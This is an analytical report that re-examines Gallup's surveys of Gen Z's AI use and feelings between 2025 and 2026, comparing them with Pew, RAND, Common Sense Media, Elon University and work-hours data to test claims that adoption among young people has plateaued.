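Earlier research found a similar income gap. CRPE's *AI is moving fast but school responses and parent opinions are not* (2025) cites a spring 2025 University of Southern California survey in which students from higher-income families were more likely to use AI and to be around it. In Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, higher-income parents are more comfortable than others with a teen using AI for fun or to look things up, but less comfortable with a teen using it for emotional support. Income doesn't explain the differences by race, since Black families earn less than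 White families on average, but Black members of Gen Z appear to use AI more.

The link with parents also makes the gap between students and adults less certain, because Gallup found nearly all its K-12 students through parents on its panel. If parents who use AI daily were overrepresented by 10 points and parents who never use it were underrepresented by 10, the 54-point difference between their children would make the student figure about 5 points too high. The true gap between students and adults would then be closer to 3 points than 8. Gen Z adults on the panel may also be keener on AI than other people their age, and some students may have hidden their use from their parents. Either would offset some of the error.

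## How daily users, occasional users and non-users feel

In its 2026 survey, Gallup found gaps of 32 to 41 points between daily users and non-users of AI on each of five feelings about it. These gaps are far larger than the 8-point difference between school students and Gen Z adults in how many use AI at least weekly.

| "Artificial intelligence makes me..." | Daily users | Occasional users (calculated) | Non-users | All Gen Z |
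|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | about 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Excited | 44% | about 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 38% | about 16% | 2% | 18% |
| Anxious | 28% | about 41% | 60% | 42% |
| Angry | 18% | about 27% | 59% | 31% |

The figures for occasional users are a calculation from rounded percentages. Gallup's written findings cover daily users, non-users and the whole generation, and the figure for the whole generation is an average of the groups, weighted by their size. Daily users are 22% of Gen Z and non-users 19%, which leaves about 59% in between. For excitement, with *x* as the unknown percentage:

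22 = (0.22 × 44) + (0.19 × 4) + (0.59 × *x*)

Daily users contribute about 9.7 of the 22 points and non-users about 0.8, which leaves 11.5 for occasional users, so *x* is about 20. Rounding could shift each calculated figure by up to 2 points, and sampling error adds a margin of up to about 5 points.

The gaps between daily users and non-users are too large to be due to chance. Each group's margin of error is at most about ±8 points, so the gaps have margins of about ±8 to 11 points.

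Occasional users include people who use AI every week and people who use it a few times a year, so the averages in the table hide some variation. Axios notes that daily users are more curious, excited and hopeful than even weekly users. Gallup's 2025 survey allows a finer breakdown for excitement. About 10% of non-users were excited that year, as were 30% of those who used AI no more than monthly. The 2026 figure for daily users, 44%, was 18 points lower than the year before, so about 62% of them were excited in 2025. The overall figure of 36% implies that about 45% of weekly users were excited. Excitement therefore rose by 15 to 20 points with each step up in frequency of use.

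### Where excitement and anger differ most

In 2026, excitement about AI differed most between daily and occasional users. It was about 24 points lower among occasional users, and another 16 points lower among non-users. Anger was only about 9 points higher among occasional users than among daily users, but another 32 points higher among non-users. Curiosity and anxiety varied more evenly with use.

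Even so, most angry young people use AI. Of the 31% of Gen Z who are angry, nearly two-thirds (about 20 percentage points) use AI at least every few months. Non-users are a small group and account for only about 11 of the 31 points.

Daily users also have doubts. In 2025, Gallup found that 43% of them expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information, while 33% expected it to help. For each of five services, including doctors, financial advisors and customer service, no more than 30% of daily users said they would prefer an AI-run version to a human one at the same price.

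Curiosity is the most common feeling in every group except non-users. Gallup calls it "the most strongly felt emotion", but the percentages measure how many people reported a feeling, not how strongly they felt it. Even among non-users, 28% are curious. Only 4% are excited, so at least 24% of non-users are curious but not excited.

### Mixed feelings and no feelings

It would be easy to read the table as a scale running from people who like AI to people who dislike it. The 2025 survey shows why that is misleading. Gallup sorted respondents by whether they agreed with the positive statements (excited or hopeful), the negative ones (anxious or angry), both or neither:

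| Feelings about AI in 2025 | Share of Gen Z |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 26% |
| Only negative | 30% |
| At least one of each | 17% |
| None of the four | 27% |

Being excited or hopeful about AI was only weakly related to being anxious or angry about it. The rows add up to 43% with a positive feeling and 47% with a negative one. If the two were unrelated, about 20% (43% of 47%) would have had both, only slightly more than the 17% who did. Some of the overlap may come from people who tend to agree with any survey statement, but this can't explain the 27% who agreed with none of the four.

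The same figures imply that about 20% were both excited and hopeful, since 36% were excited, 27% were hopeful and 43% were at least one of the two. Similarly, about 16% were both anxious and angry. Roughly three-quarters of angry people were therefore also anxious, while more than half of anxious people weren't angry.

In 2026, 44% of daily users were excited about AI and 38% were hopeful. If about three-quarters of the hopeful ones were also excited, as was true of Gen Z overall in 2025, then close to half of daily users were neither. Many of them probably see AI as an ordinary tool.

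### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Gen Z's use of AI barely changed between the two surveys, but their feelings about it became much more negative. Across the whole generation, the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%, while the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. The share who felt anxious barely moved, from 41% to 42%.

The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with margins of error estimated as they were for the change in use. The survey included about 660 daily users and about 730 non-users in 2025, and about 350 daily users and about 300 non-users in 2026.

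| Change since 2025 | All Gen Z | Daily users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | −14 (±4) | −18 (±9) | about −6 (±4) |
| Hopeful | −9 (±4) | −11 (±9) | no 2025 figure |
| Anxious | +1 (±4) | −1 (±9) | +5 (±10) |
| Angry | +9 (±4) | "statistically similar" | no 2025 figure |

The three large changes in the whole generation are well beyond their margins of error. The fall in excitement among daily users is too, although it could be anywhere from 9 to 27 points. The fall in their hope is only just significant and could be as small as 2 points. Excitement among non-users probably fell, though the usual formula for margins of error is less reliable for percentages this close to zero. Anxiety did not change significantly among daily users or non-users.

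The survey supports Walsh's report that anger was growing, but not that anxiety was growing too. In the same article, Gallup's Zach Hrynowski called anger and anxiety the most prevalent emotions of 2026. They were the most common of the four feelings that Gallup measured in both years, but curiosity, which was not one of those four, was more common than either.

In both years, the survey found that the more young people used AI, the better they felt about it. Lichtenberg (2026) claimed the opposite in a Fortune article, *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational*, partly because daily users' feelings had worsened more than non-users' had. That is correct for excitement, but only about 10% of non-users were excited in 2025, so their figure could not have fallen by 18 points, as daily users' did. The share who were excited fell by more than half among non-users and by less than a third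 among daily users.

### Changed feelings or a different mix of users?

The fall in average excitement didn't come from people moving from more excited groups to less excited ones. Between the surveys, the share of daily users rose from 19% to 22% and the share of non-users fell from about 21% to 19%. On their own, both changes would have made Gen Z slightly more excited.

To see how much, the 2025 feelings can be combined with the 2026 mix of users. In 2025, about 62% of daily users, 37% of occasional users and 10% of non-users were excited (the figure for occasional users is again a calculation). With the groups at their 2026 sizes, that gives:

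(0.22 × 62) + (0.59 × 37) + (0.19 × 10) ≈ 37

Overall excitement fell from 36% to 22%. If excitement within each group had stayed the same, the change in the mix of daily users, occasional users and non-users would have raised the overall figure to 37%. Lower excitement within the groups therefore reduced it by about 15 points. Occasional users account for about 10 of those points, daily users for 4 and non-users for 1. Excitement fell by about 17 points among occasional users and by almost the same amount among daily users, so occasional users contributed more only because there are many more of them.

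The fall in excitement among daily users could still partly reflect a change in who they are. Some people may have started using AI every day because a school or employer expected it, without being excited about it. But growth in the group can't explain the whole drop. Even if the original daily users had stayed as excited as before and none of the newcomers were excited, the share who were excited would have fallen from 62% to about 54%, but it fell to 44%. A change in membership could explain the rest only if many excited daily users had also cut back and less excited people had replaced them.

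Gallup didn't follow individuals, so it can't rule out such an exchange. But if people move between groups without changing how they feel, the total for the generation stays the same. Since the two surveys covered nearly the same birth years, the overall 14-point fall means a substantial number of young people became less excited.

### Who became angrier

Most of the added anger came from people who don't use AI daily. Gallup describes daily users' anger as statistically similar in the two years, so any measured rise was smaller than the margin of error, about 7 points. If their anger was already 18% in 2025, daily users account for only about half a point of the generation's 9-point rise, because there were more of them in 2026. If it was as low as 11%, they account for about 2 points. So at least 7 of the 9 points must have come from occasional users and non-users. In these two groups combined,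 anger rose from about 23–25% in 2025 to about 35% in 2026.

Non-users can't account for all of that increase in anger. If about 27% of occasional users had been angry in 2025, as in 2026, fewer than 20% of non-users would have to have been angry for the overall figure to be 22%. That would make non-users less angry than occasional users, but Gallup's 2025 report found more negative feelings among people who used AI less. Occasional users almost certainly became angrier too, although the published figures don't show by how much.

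In the closing section of *The AI Paradox*, Gallup writes that "negative sentiment is rising even among frequent users" and uses this to argue that access to AI tools is not enough. But daily users' anxiety and anger, the two negative feelings in the survey, didn't change significantly. The statement could be true if "frequent users" includes weekly users, or if losing excitement counts as negative sentiment. Daily users seem mainly to have become less excited rather than angrier. In its own article about the survey, Gallup is more careful and says only that daily users' positivity declined.

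Hrynowski went further in an interview for *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), published by The 74, a news site that the Walton Family Foundation helps fund. He said that "super users", a term similar to the one Gallup's 2025 report uses for daily users, had become much less excited and hopeful, and also "more angry". He may have been describing a rise in anger that was too small to be significant. If so, his statement is true of the people surveyed but may not hold for daily users in general.

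Anger rose by 9 points while anxiety stayed level, although the two often go together. People who were already anxious may have become angry too. In 2025, about a quarter of the generation was anxious but not angry, which is more than enough to account for the rise. Gallup's report doesn't include the share of respondents with each combination of feelings in 2026, which would be needed to test this explanation.

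### Could the questionnaire explain the fall?

The new statement about curiosity could have affected the other answers, because the 2025 list offered only two positive feelings. Someone interested in AI might have agreed in 2025 that it made them excited because no other statement fit better, then chosen "curious" instead in 2026. But respondents could agree with both statements, so the effect was probably small, and it wouldn't explain the rise in anger.

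Other questions in the survey, which don't depend on that list, mostly moved in the same direction.

| What Gen Z said about AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It can help them work faster | 66% | 56% |
| It can help them learn faster | 53% | 46% |
| It will help them come up with new ideas | 42% | 31% |
| It will help them search for accurate information | 43% | 37% |
| It will hurt their ability to think carefully about information | 49% | 42% |

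The first four changes are all unfavorable to AI and larger than the margin of about 4 points. The share of Gen Z workers who thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits also rose, from 37% to 48%. Outside Gallup, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports rising concern.

The last row is an exception, because fewer people expected AI to harm their thinking in 2026 than in 2025. Gallup says concern about this did not change significantly, although a 7-point fall is larger than the margin of error. Gallup may have been comparing the shares who expected AI to help, which were 22% and 25%. Gen Z became less convinced that AI is useful, but its biggest worry about thinking skills stayed the same or eased.

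### Possible reasons for the anger

Gallup didn't ask respondents why they felt as they did, so explanations for the change are guesses. Hrynowski's main explanation is jobs. He told The 74 that high school seniors and college students may feel AI is overturning the careers they have been preparing for. He told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, and suggested that worse prospects for entry-level workers may be making them angry.

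The growing concern among workers fits this explanation. The age pattern fits it less well, since the oldest members of Gen Z are in their late 20s and most of them left college years ago. They were the angriest group in 2026, but that doesn't show that their anger rose the most, since they may have been the angriest in 2025 as well.

The aging of the sample explains very little of the 9-point rise in anger. Even if anger were 30 points more common among the 29-year-olds who joined the sample than among the 13-year-olds who left, the change would add only about 2 points.

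Hrynowski also linked distrust of AI to what young people have learned about the harms of social media. He told The 74 that many respondents came of age as Vivek Murthy, then the U.S. surgeon general, called for a warning about social media use. Murthy made that call in 2024, before either survey, so it better explains lasting wariness than a sharp rise in anger between March 2025 and early 2026.

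## What other surveys of young Americans found

Gallup's two surveys are too imprecise to show whether Gen Z's use of AI stopped growing or just grew slowly. Other pollsters who asked Americans about AI over roughly the same year found that use grew slowly among young adults but much faster among middle school students and adults over 30.

### Young adults and older adults

The closest match to Gallup's survey is Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center study. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, finishing the day before Gallup began. Like Gallup, Pew used a probability-based panel. Its overall response rate, counting everyone it first approached, was 3%. The margin of error for the 723 respondents aged 18 to 29 is ±4.3 points.

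Pew asked whether people "ever use" an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Among adults under 30, 66% said yes, compared with 55% in August 2024, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). The 2024 question was whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, so people who had tried one and stopped would have said yes. They should say no to the 2026 question, so the share of current users probably rose by more than 11 points.

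Much of that growth seems to have come before Gallup's first survey in March 2025. Pew has also asked about ChatGPT on its own every year since 2023, and Park and McClain's *Appendix* (2026) gives the results by age:

| Adults who use ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| Ages 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
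| Ages 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

The 2025 survey ran from February 24 to March 2, so Pew and Gallup measured change over almost the same 12 months. In that time, Pew found that ChatGPT use among adults under 30 rose by 3 points, after rising by 15 the year before. Gallup found that the share of Gen Z adults using AI at least weekly also rose by 3 points, from 45% to 48%.

The two Pew trends are consistent with each other. If ChatGPT use grew evenly between early 2024 and early 2025, about 8 points of that 15-point rise came after August 2024. Adding the 3-point rise from the following year gives 11 points, the same as the rise in chatbot use.

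Pew's 3-point rise is no more precise than Gallup's. If Pew had about as many young respondents in 2025 as in 2026, the margin of error on the change is about 6 points. Averaging Pew's result with Gallup's for Gen Z adults gives a rise of 3 points, with a margin of error of about 4. This average is only a rough guide, because Pew measured any use of ChatGPT and Gallup measured at least weekly use of AI. But it suggests that use among young adults probably rose by no more than about 7 points and may not have risen at all.

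The comparison with older adults is better evidence of a slowdown. ChatGPT use rose 14 points among people aged 30 to 49, 11 points more than among adults under 30. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Pew changed the ChatGPT question in 2026 in the same way as the chatbot question. The change could have lowered the figure more for young adults, since more of them had tried ChatGPT and could have stopped using it. That might explain a few points of the difference, but hardly all 11. Young adults switching to other chatbots can't explain it either. Only about 5% of them use a chatbot but not ChatGPT (66% minus 61%). Even if they had all started in the past year, chatbot use would have risen by about 8 points.

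One possible reason for the slowdown is young adults' growing concern about AI, which Park documents. Another is that the people most interested in chatbots had already started using them. Only about one in five adults who don't use chatbots told Pew they were at least somewhat likely to start in the next 12 months. If the same is true of young non-users, about 7% of all young adults would be at least somewhat likely to start. But most of the people who answered that question were older, and people often predict their own behavior badly.

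Adults aged 30 to 49 have almost caught up, with 61% using chatbots. Gallup claims that adoption among young people has stalled. Pew's data support the weaker claim that use is growing more slowly among young adults than among those aged 30 to 49.

### Why Pew found more daily users

Pew found that 31% of adults under 30 use chatbots daily, while Gallup found that 22% of Gen Z use AI daily. This 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gallup's inclusion of teenagers doesn't explain the gap either, because McClain and colleagues found that about three in ten teens also use chatbots daily.

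Pew found more daily users than Gallup did, even though it found fewer users overall. It classed 34% of adults under 30 as not using chatbots, while 19% of Gen Z told Gallup that they never use AI.

The most likely explanation is the choice of answers:

| Pew's options for chatbot users | Gallup's options for everyone |
|---|---|
| Almost constantly | Daily |
| Several times a day | Weekly |
| About once a day | Monthly |
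| Several times a week | Once every few months |
| Less often | Never |

Pew's "about once a day" is looser than Gallup's "daily", so someone who uses ChatGPT only on weekdays could choose the first in Pew's survey and still choose "weekly" in Gallup's. In Pew's survey, 11% of adults under 30 chose "about once a day" and 21% chose one of the two more frequent answers. That 21% is close to Gallup's 22%, so the gap would almost disappear if most of the "about once a day" group would have chosen "weekly" in Gallup's survey.

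The order of the options may also matter, because people often assume the middle of a scale is normal. The middle option is "about once a day" for Pew and "monthly" for Gallup. Some people may also have left out work use when Gallup asked about their "daily life". Pew's question had no such limit, and 41% of employed adults under 30 told Pew they use chatbots for work.

The two surveys seem to agree better on weekly use. Among all non-daily chatbot users in Pew's survey, about four in ten use chatbots several times a week. If the same is true of young adults, about 45% of them use chatbots at least several times a week, and those who use them once a week would raise that figure slightly. In Gallup's survey, 48% of Gen Z adults use AI at least weekly. At least weekly use is therefore probably a more reliable measure than daily use, because it depends less on how people who use AI almost every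 day describe their use.

### Chatbots, "artificial intelligence" and search summaries

Pew's survey also shows how much difference the word "AI" makes. In answers given by the same people in the same week, 24% of all adults said they use a chatbot at least once a day, but 51% said they interact with "artificial intelligence" that often.

When Pew asked what type of AI first comes to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots, the most common answer. Others mentioned robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), generative AI or language models (6%), and search engines (3%). This makes it less certain that Gallup's respondents took "AI" to mean chatbots, as participants in Gallup's test interviews abroad generally did. Young Americans may be more likely than older ones to think of chatbots, since 66% of adults under 30 have heard a lot about them, versus 20% of adults 65 and over.

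What people count as AI may also have changed. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 41% of adults told Pew that they interacted with AI at least once a day. This fell to 34% in February 2024, then rose to 40% that August, 46% in June 2025 and 51% in February 2026. People almost certainly didn't interact with AI less in early 2024 than in December 2022. A more plausible explanation is that publicity about chatbots led some people to stop thinking of maps or shopping recommendations as AI, although other questions in the 2022 survey may also have affected the answers. If so, such a change could easily produce a difference as large as Gallup's 4-point rise, or hide a real one.

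AI summaries in search results add to the uncertainty. Pew found that 72% of adults under 30 read them, while 20% said they don't and 7% weren't sure. People who read the summaries but never use a chatbot could account for much of the difference between Gallup's 81% who use AI at all and Pew's 66% who use chatbots. Pew didn't ask how often people read the summaries, so it is unclear how much they add to at least weekly use. But if more people counted them as AI in 2026 than in 2025, Gallup's 4-point rise overstates the growth in deliberate use.

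### Teenagers and homework

The evidence for a plateau is weaker among school students. McClain and colleagues' Pew survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 found that 64% used chatbots and 54% had used them for schoolwork. It ran from September 25 to October 9, 2025, and has a margin of error of ±3.3 points.

Earlier Pew surveys found much less use for schoolwork, at 13% in 2023 and 26% in 2024, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Those surveys asked only about ChatGPT, so some of the rise to 54%, though probably a small part, comes from asking about all chatbots. Among adults under 30, the same change raises the figure by only 5 points, from 61% to 66%. Teens may rely more on other chatbots, especially if their school provides one, but a large part of the 28-point rise is probably real. Some of it may have come before Gallup's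 first survey in March 2025.

RAND's homework surveys took place between Gallup's two surveys. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) draws on RAND's American Youth Panel. MeriTalk SLG, a government technology news site, reports that 1,214 people took part in December 2025, and that the share of students using AI for homework had risen from 48% in May to 62%. In middle school it rose from 30% to 46%.

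News reports differ on how much the figure for high school students rose. Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, reports a rise from 49% to 60%, while K-12 Dive reports a rise from 49% to 63%. Both increases exceed ten points in seven months.

The groups in RAND's survey are fairly small. If each school level had about 400 respondents, and weighting reduced precision as much as in Gallup's survey, the margin of error on each change would be about 10 points, or less if many of the same people answered both times. The 16-point rise in middle school is clearly larger than 10 points, but an 11-point rise in high school would be barely statistically significant.

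The overall rise of 14 points is harder to explain. eSchool News describes use among college students, who are roughly a third of all students from sixth grade through college, as relatively steady. If their use had stayed level, the increases in middle and high school would have raised the overall share by only about 9 or 10 points. Either college students' use also rose, or the December sample had a larger share of older students, who use AI the most. The figures for each school level are therefore safer to rely on than the total.

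The time of year could also have affected the results. RAND compared May of one school year with December of the next, and students may have different kinds of homework in those months. Another survey in December 2026 would remove that problem. The students' ages can't explain the rise, since middle schoolers are on average about five months younger in December than in May, and younger students use AI less.

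Homework use can grow without much change in weekly use, so RAND's results don't necessarily conflict with Gallup's, which show at least weekly use among K-12 students rising by only about 3 points after allowing for age. Suppose that 12 in every 100 high school students started using AI for homework. If four of them already used it every week for other purposes, and another four used it for homework only once a month, Gallup's figure would rise by 4 points. Gallup's margin of error is also about 6 points, so the true rise could be larger.

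Chatbot use in RAND's December survey was similar to that in Pew's autumn survey. Prothero reports that 61% of high school students and 49% of middle school students in RAND's survey used chatbots, compared with 64% of teens in Pew's. The College Board's figure for schoolwork, 84%, is much higher than RAND's for homework. Surveys can evidently differ by more than 20 points even on similar questions, so only repeated surveys by the same organization are much use for measuring growth.

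RAND's more recent work also points to growth, since Diliberti describes AI use among parents and teens as rising fast from 2025 to 2026.

### Children too young for Gallup's survey

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, published several surveys in 2026, including a census of media use among 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. According to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026), the census ran from March 18 to 26, shortly after Gallup's survey, and included a question about whether children had ever tried a chatbot.

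The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, reported in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used one, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. The figure for everyone aged 9 to 17 was 67%, which implies about 82% for those aged 13 to 17.

That is 18 points higher than Pew's figure for the same ages six months earlier. Some teens may have started using chatbots in between, but the wording probably explains more of the gap. "Ever tried" includes people who used a chatbot once and wouldn't be counted as weekly users.

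Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) describes another survey, about schoolwork. Education Week reports that NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17 from April 30 to May 14, 2026, and that most used AI for schoolwork.

These surveys show how common AI use had become by spring 2026, but not how fast it was growing. Common Sense Media (2026) calls its separate report on AI use by tweens and teens the first in a series, and plans to survey new groups of young people in later years. Those surveys would help show whether the growth RAND found among middle schoolers continues.

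### Adults of all ages

Use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, has grown rapidly among adults as a whole. Elon University surveyed 1,505 adults from May 14 to 18, 2026, and found that 65% had used one in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*).

The two figures may not measure the same thing. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) describes the 52% as adults who "now use" language models, but SSRS, which ran the poll, refers to people who "have used" them. If the 2025 question had no time limit, fewer than 52% had used a language model in any given week, and weekly use rose by more than 13 points.

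On the other hand, 65% looks high compared with Pew's finding, three months earlier, that 49% of adults ever use chatbots. Most of the difference seems to involve one product:

| Chatbot | Ever use, February 2026 (Pew) | Used in past week, May 2026 (Elon) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 43% |
| Gemini | 24% | 38% |
| Copilot | 17% | 19% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 13% |

Google uses Gemini models to write the summaries in its search results, so some people who had only done a Google search may have told Elon that they used Gemini. Gemini may also have gained many users during the spring, so the gap doesn't show that Elon's figure is wrong. But part of the growth could come from AI that people encountered without looking for it.

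Rainie and Anderson say that use grew in every demographic group, which would include young adults. They point to striking growth among people of color, workers and parents of children under 18. Many of those parents are in their 30s and 40s, the ages at which Pew also found rapid growth.

Young adults who already use AI may be doing more with it. In Elon's survey, 36% of language model users aged 18 to 29 said they had built their own AI agent, a version of the software set up to carry out particular tasks, compared with 20% of users of all ages. A single measurement can't show a trend, but this one gives some reason to doubt Gallup's claim that Gen Z's relationship with AI is not deepening.

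### Where the evidence supports a plateau

The surveys that measured change since early 2025 can be set side by side, although the periods differ and only Gallup kept the same question about use in general:

| Group | Measure | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z adults | AI at least weekly | Gallup | 45% (March 2025) | 48% (February–March 2026) |
| Ages 18–29 | ChatGPT, any use | Park and McClain | 58% (February–March 2025) | 61% (February 2026) |
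| Ages 30–49 | ChatGPT, any use | Park and McClain | 41% (February–March 2025) | 55% (February 2026) |
| High school students | AI for homework | Schwartz and Diliberti | 49% (May 2025) | 60% or 63% (December 2025) |
| Middle school students | AI for homework | Schwartz and Diliberti | 30% (May 2025) | 46% (December 2025) |
| All adults | Language models | Rainie and Anderson | 52% (early 2025) | 65% (May 2026) |

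A plateau is most believable for adults under 30. Two organizations, using different panels and questions, both found that AI use in this group rose by about 3 points over almost the same year, while older adults' use grew much faster. Both changes were increases, so "slow growth" is a better description than "no growth".

The share of high school students who use AI every week may have barely changed, but the share who use it for homework almost certainly rose. Schools would probably be wrong to conclude from Gallup's result that AI has stopped spreading among their students.

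The evidence contradicts a plateau in AI use among middle school students, but Gallup's 2026 survey could hardly have detected the growth because its youngest respondents were 14, which left out most of middle school. Many of the students in RAND's middle school group were born after 2012, so they aren't part of Gen Z. As long as Gallup surveys the same birth years, its sample will miss more and more of the growth among younger students.

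## How much AI is used: working hours and product records

Most of the surveys described so far count people who use AI, and that number can stay level while the amount of use grows. Suppose 50 out of 100 young people each ask a chatbot one question a week, and a year later the same 50 each ask six a week. The share using AI at least weekly is still 50%, but the number of weekly questions has risen from 50 to 300. Gallup's scale would show some of that growth if people moved from "weekly" to "daily", but not if they asked all six questions on the same day each week. It also would not show any growth among people who already use AI daily.

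Gallup writes that Gen Z's level use of AI "stands in contrast to broader market trends". Its two examples are a 50% rise in workers' access to AI in 2025 and an increase in generative AI's share of working hours from 4.1% to 5.7%. Both are quite different measures from the share of Gen Z who use AI.

### Where the 50% comes from

Gallup supports both figures with a single footnote, which cites *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), a blog post about a survey of individuals, published by the St. Louis Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. The 50% probably comes from somewhere else, because it matches a finding in *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) by the consulting firm Deloitte, which reported that the share of workers with company-approved AI tools had grown by 50% in a year, from under 40% to about 60%.

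Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries, rather than workers. All of them were directly involved in their companies' AI projects. The figure therefore covers employees of every age, but only at companies that already had such projects. Deloitte ran the survey in August and September 2025, so the year of growth ended well before the end of 2025.

Deloitte found that even among workers with approved tools, fewer than 60% used them in their daily workflow, about the same as the year before. That would be roughly a third of all workers at these companies. But in August 2025, only 10% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work daily, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Either Deloitte's companies were far ahead of the typical American workplace, or their executives overestimated how much their staff used AI, or both.

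### How economists estimate work hours

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming produce the hours figures from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Its respondents come from a paid opt-in panel, not a probability-based one. However, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey closely matches government data on employment, earnings and hours worked. The survey's estimate of ChatGPT use is also close to that of a survey that recruited people at random addresses.

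Few people could say how many minutes they spent using AI last week, so the survey uses questions about days and ranges of time. According to the notes by Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week report whether they used it on one workday, more than one or every workday. They also report how long they actively used it on those days: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. The economists combine these answers with the days and hours each person worked to calculate the lowest and highest possible amounts of use. They publish the midpoint and count non-users as zero.

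Suppose someone worked 40 hours over five days and used AI on more than one day but not every day, for 15 minutes to an hour on each day of use. That person used AI for at least 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 hours and at most 4 × 1 = 4 hours. The midpoint is 2.25 hours, or 5.6% of the working week, but the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

The range is also wide for the workforce as a whole. St. Louis Fed economists estimated in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) that AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of all work hours in 2024. The midpoint is about 3.4%, which is 0.7 points below the 4.1% figure. That gap is nearly half the size of the rise Gallup cites. The economists later revised their 2024 results because they had changed the order of the questions, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

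The midpoint can still be a reasonable guide to change, as long as people's true use within each bracket stays about the same. But it misses some increases in use, a milder version of the problem with Gallup's scale. For example, someone who goes from one hour a day to nearly four stays in the same bracket.

### What has happened to work hours since

*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the latest estimate, that workers used AI for 6.3% of their work hours in May 2026. That is about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI.

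The share of working hours spent using AI may not have risen steadily to 6.3%. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, economists at the St. Louis Fed put it at 5.2% in January and February 2026. If that figure belongs to the same series, the share fell after the 5.7% that Gallup cites, then rose by more than a percentage point in about three months. Habits are unlikely to change that abruptly, so some of the movement is probably noise. If the series is the same, the share would also have been below 5.7% when Gallup began its second Gen Z survey.

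The starting point doesn't fit Gallup's description either. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the blog of the St. Louis Fed's economic database, FRED, dates the 4.1% to the second half of 2024, so some of the rise may have come before Gallup's first Gen Z survey, in March 2025.

Work hours can grow because more people use AI or because each user spends more time on it. The FRED Blog also gives the share of workers who used AI for their job in the past week, which makes a rough split possible:

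| | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 39% |
| All work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% | 54% |
| Hours assisted per user (calculated) | about 14.5% | about 16% | about 11% |

The last row divides the second row by the first, assuming that users and non-users work similar hours. It suggests that about three-quarters of the growth in hours came from additional users. People who use AI at work seem to spend somewhat more time on it than users did in 2024, but the workforce isn't a case where a level share of users hides rapid growth in use.

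The share who used AI for work in the past week is a fairer comparison with Gen Z, because it is much closer to Gallup's measure of at least weekly use than access or hours are. It rose by 11 points in 21 months, or about 6 points a year. Gen Z's at least weekly use rose by 4 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, so a 6-point rise is well within that margin.

### Why the three figures don't compare

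Much of the apparent contrast between young people and the market comes from how Gallup expresses each change.

| Measure | Whom it describes | Earlier | Later | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to approved AI tools | Workers in 24 countries, according to executives | under 40% | about 60% | about 20 | about 50% |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | US workers aged 18–64 | 4.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 | 39% |
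| At least weekly use of AI | Americans aged 13–28, then 14–29 | 47% | 51% | 4 | 9% |

Hours changed the least in points, but Gen Z's use changed the least in relative terms. Relative growth is easier from a low base. A 50% increase in Gen Z's weekly use would have brought it to about 70% in one year.

The three measures also change for different reasons. When a company buys chatbot licenses for all its staff, access rises even if nobody uses them. When an employee who already uses AI weekly starts using it for an hour a day, only the hours change. A student who starts asking ChatGPT about homework every Monday raises weekly use without affecting the other two.

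Figures that people describe with the same word, such as "adoption", can differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the first figure, a corner shop and a large bank each count as one firm, and a firm may not count employees' use of chatbots on their own initiative.

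### Gallup's tracking of the workforce

Gallup's quarterly survey of US employees is better evidence for its contrast than the two figures it chose. The survey asks how often employees use AI at work and draws on the same panel as the Gen Z sample. Kemp reports the results for 2025, Gallup reports those for early 2026, and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports those for the second quarter. The latest results are on Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

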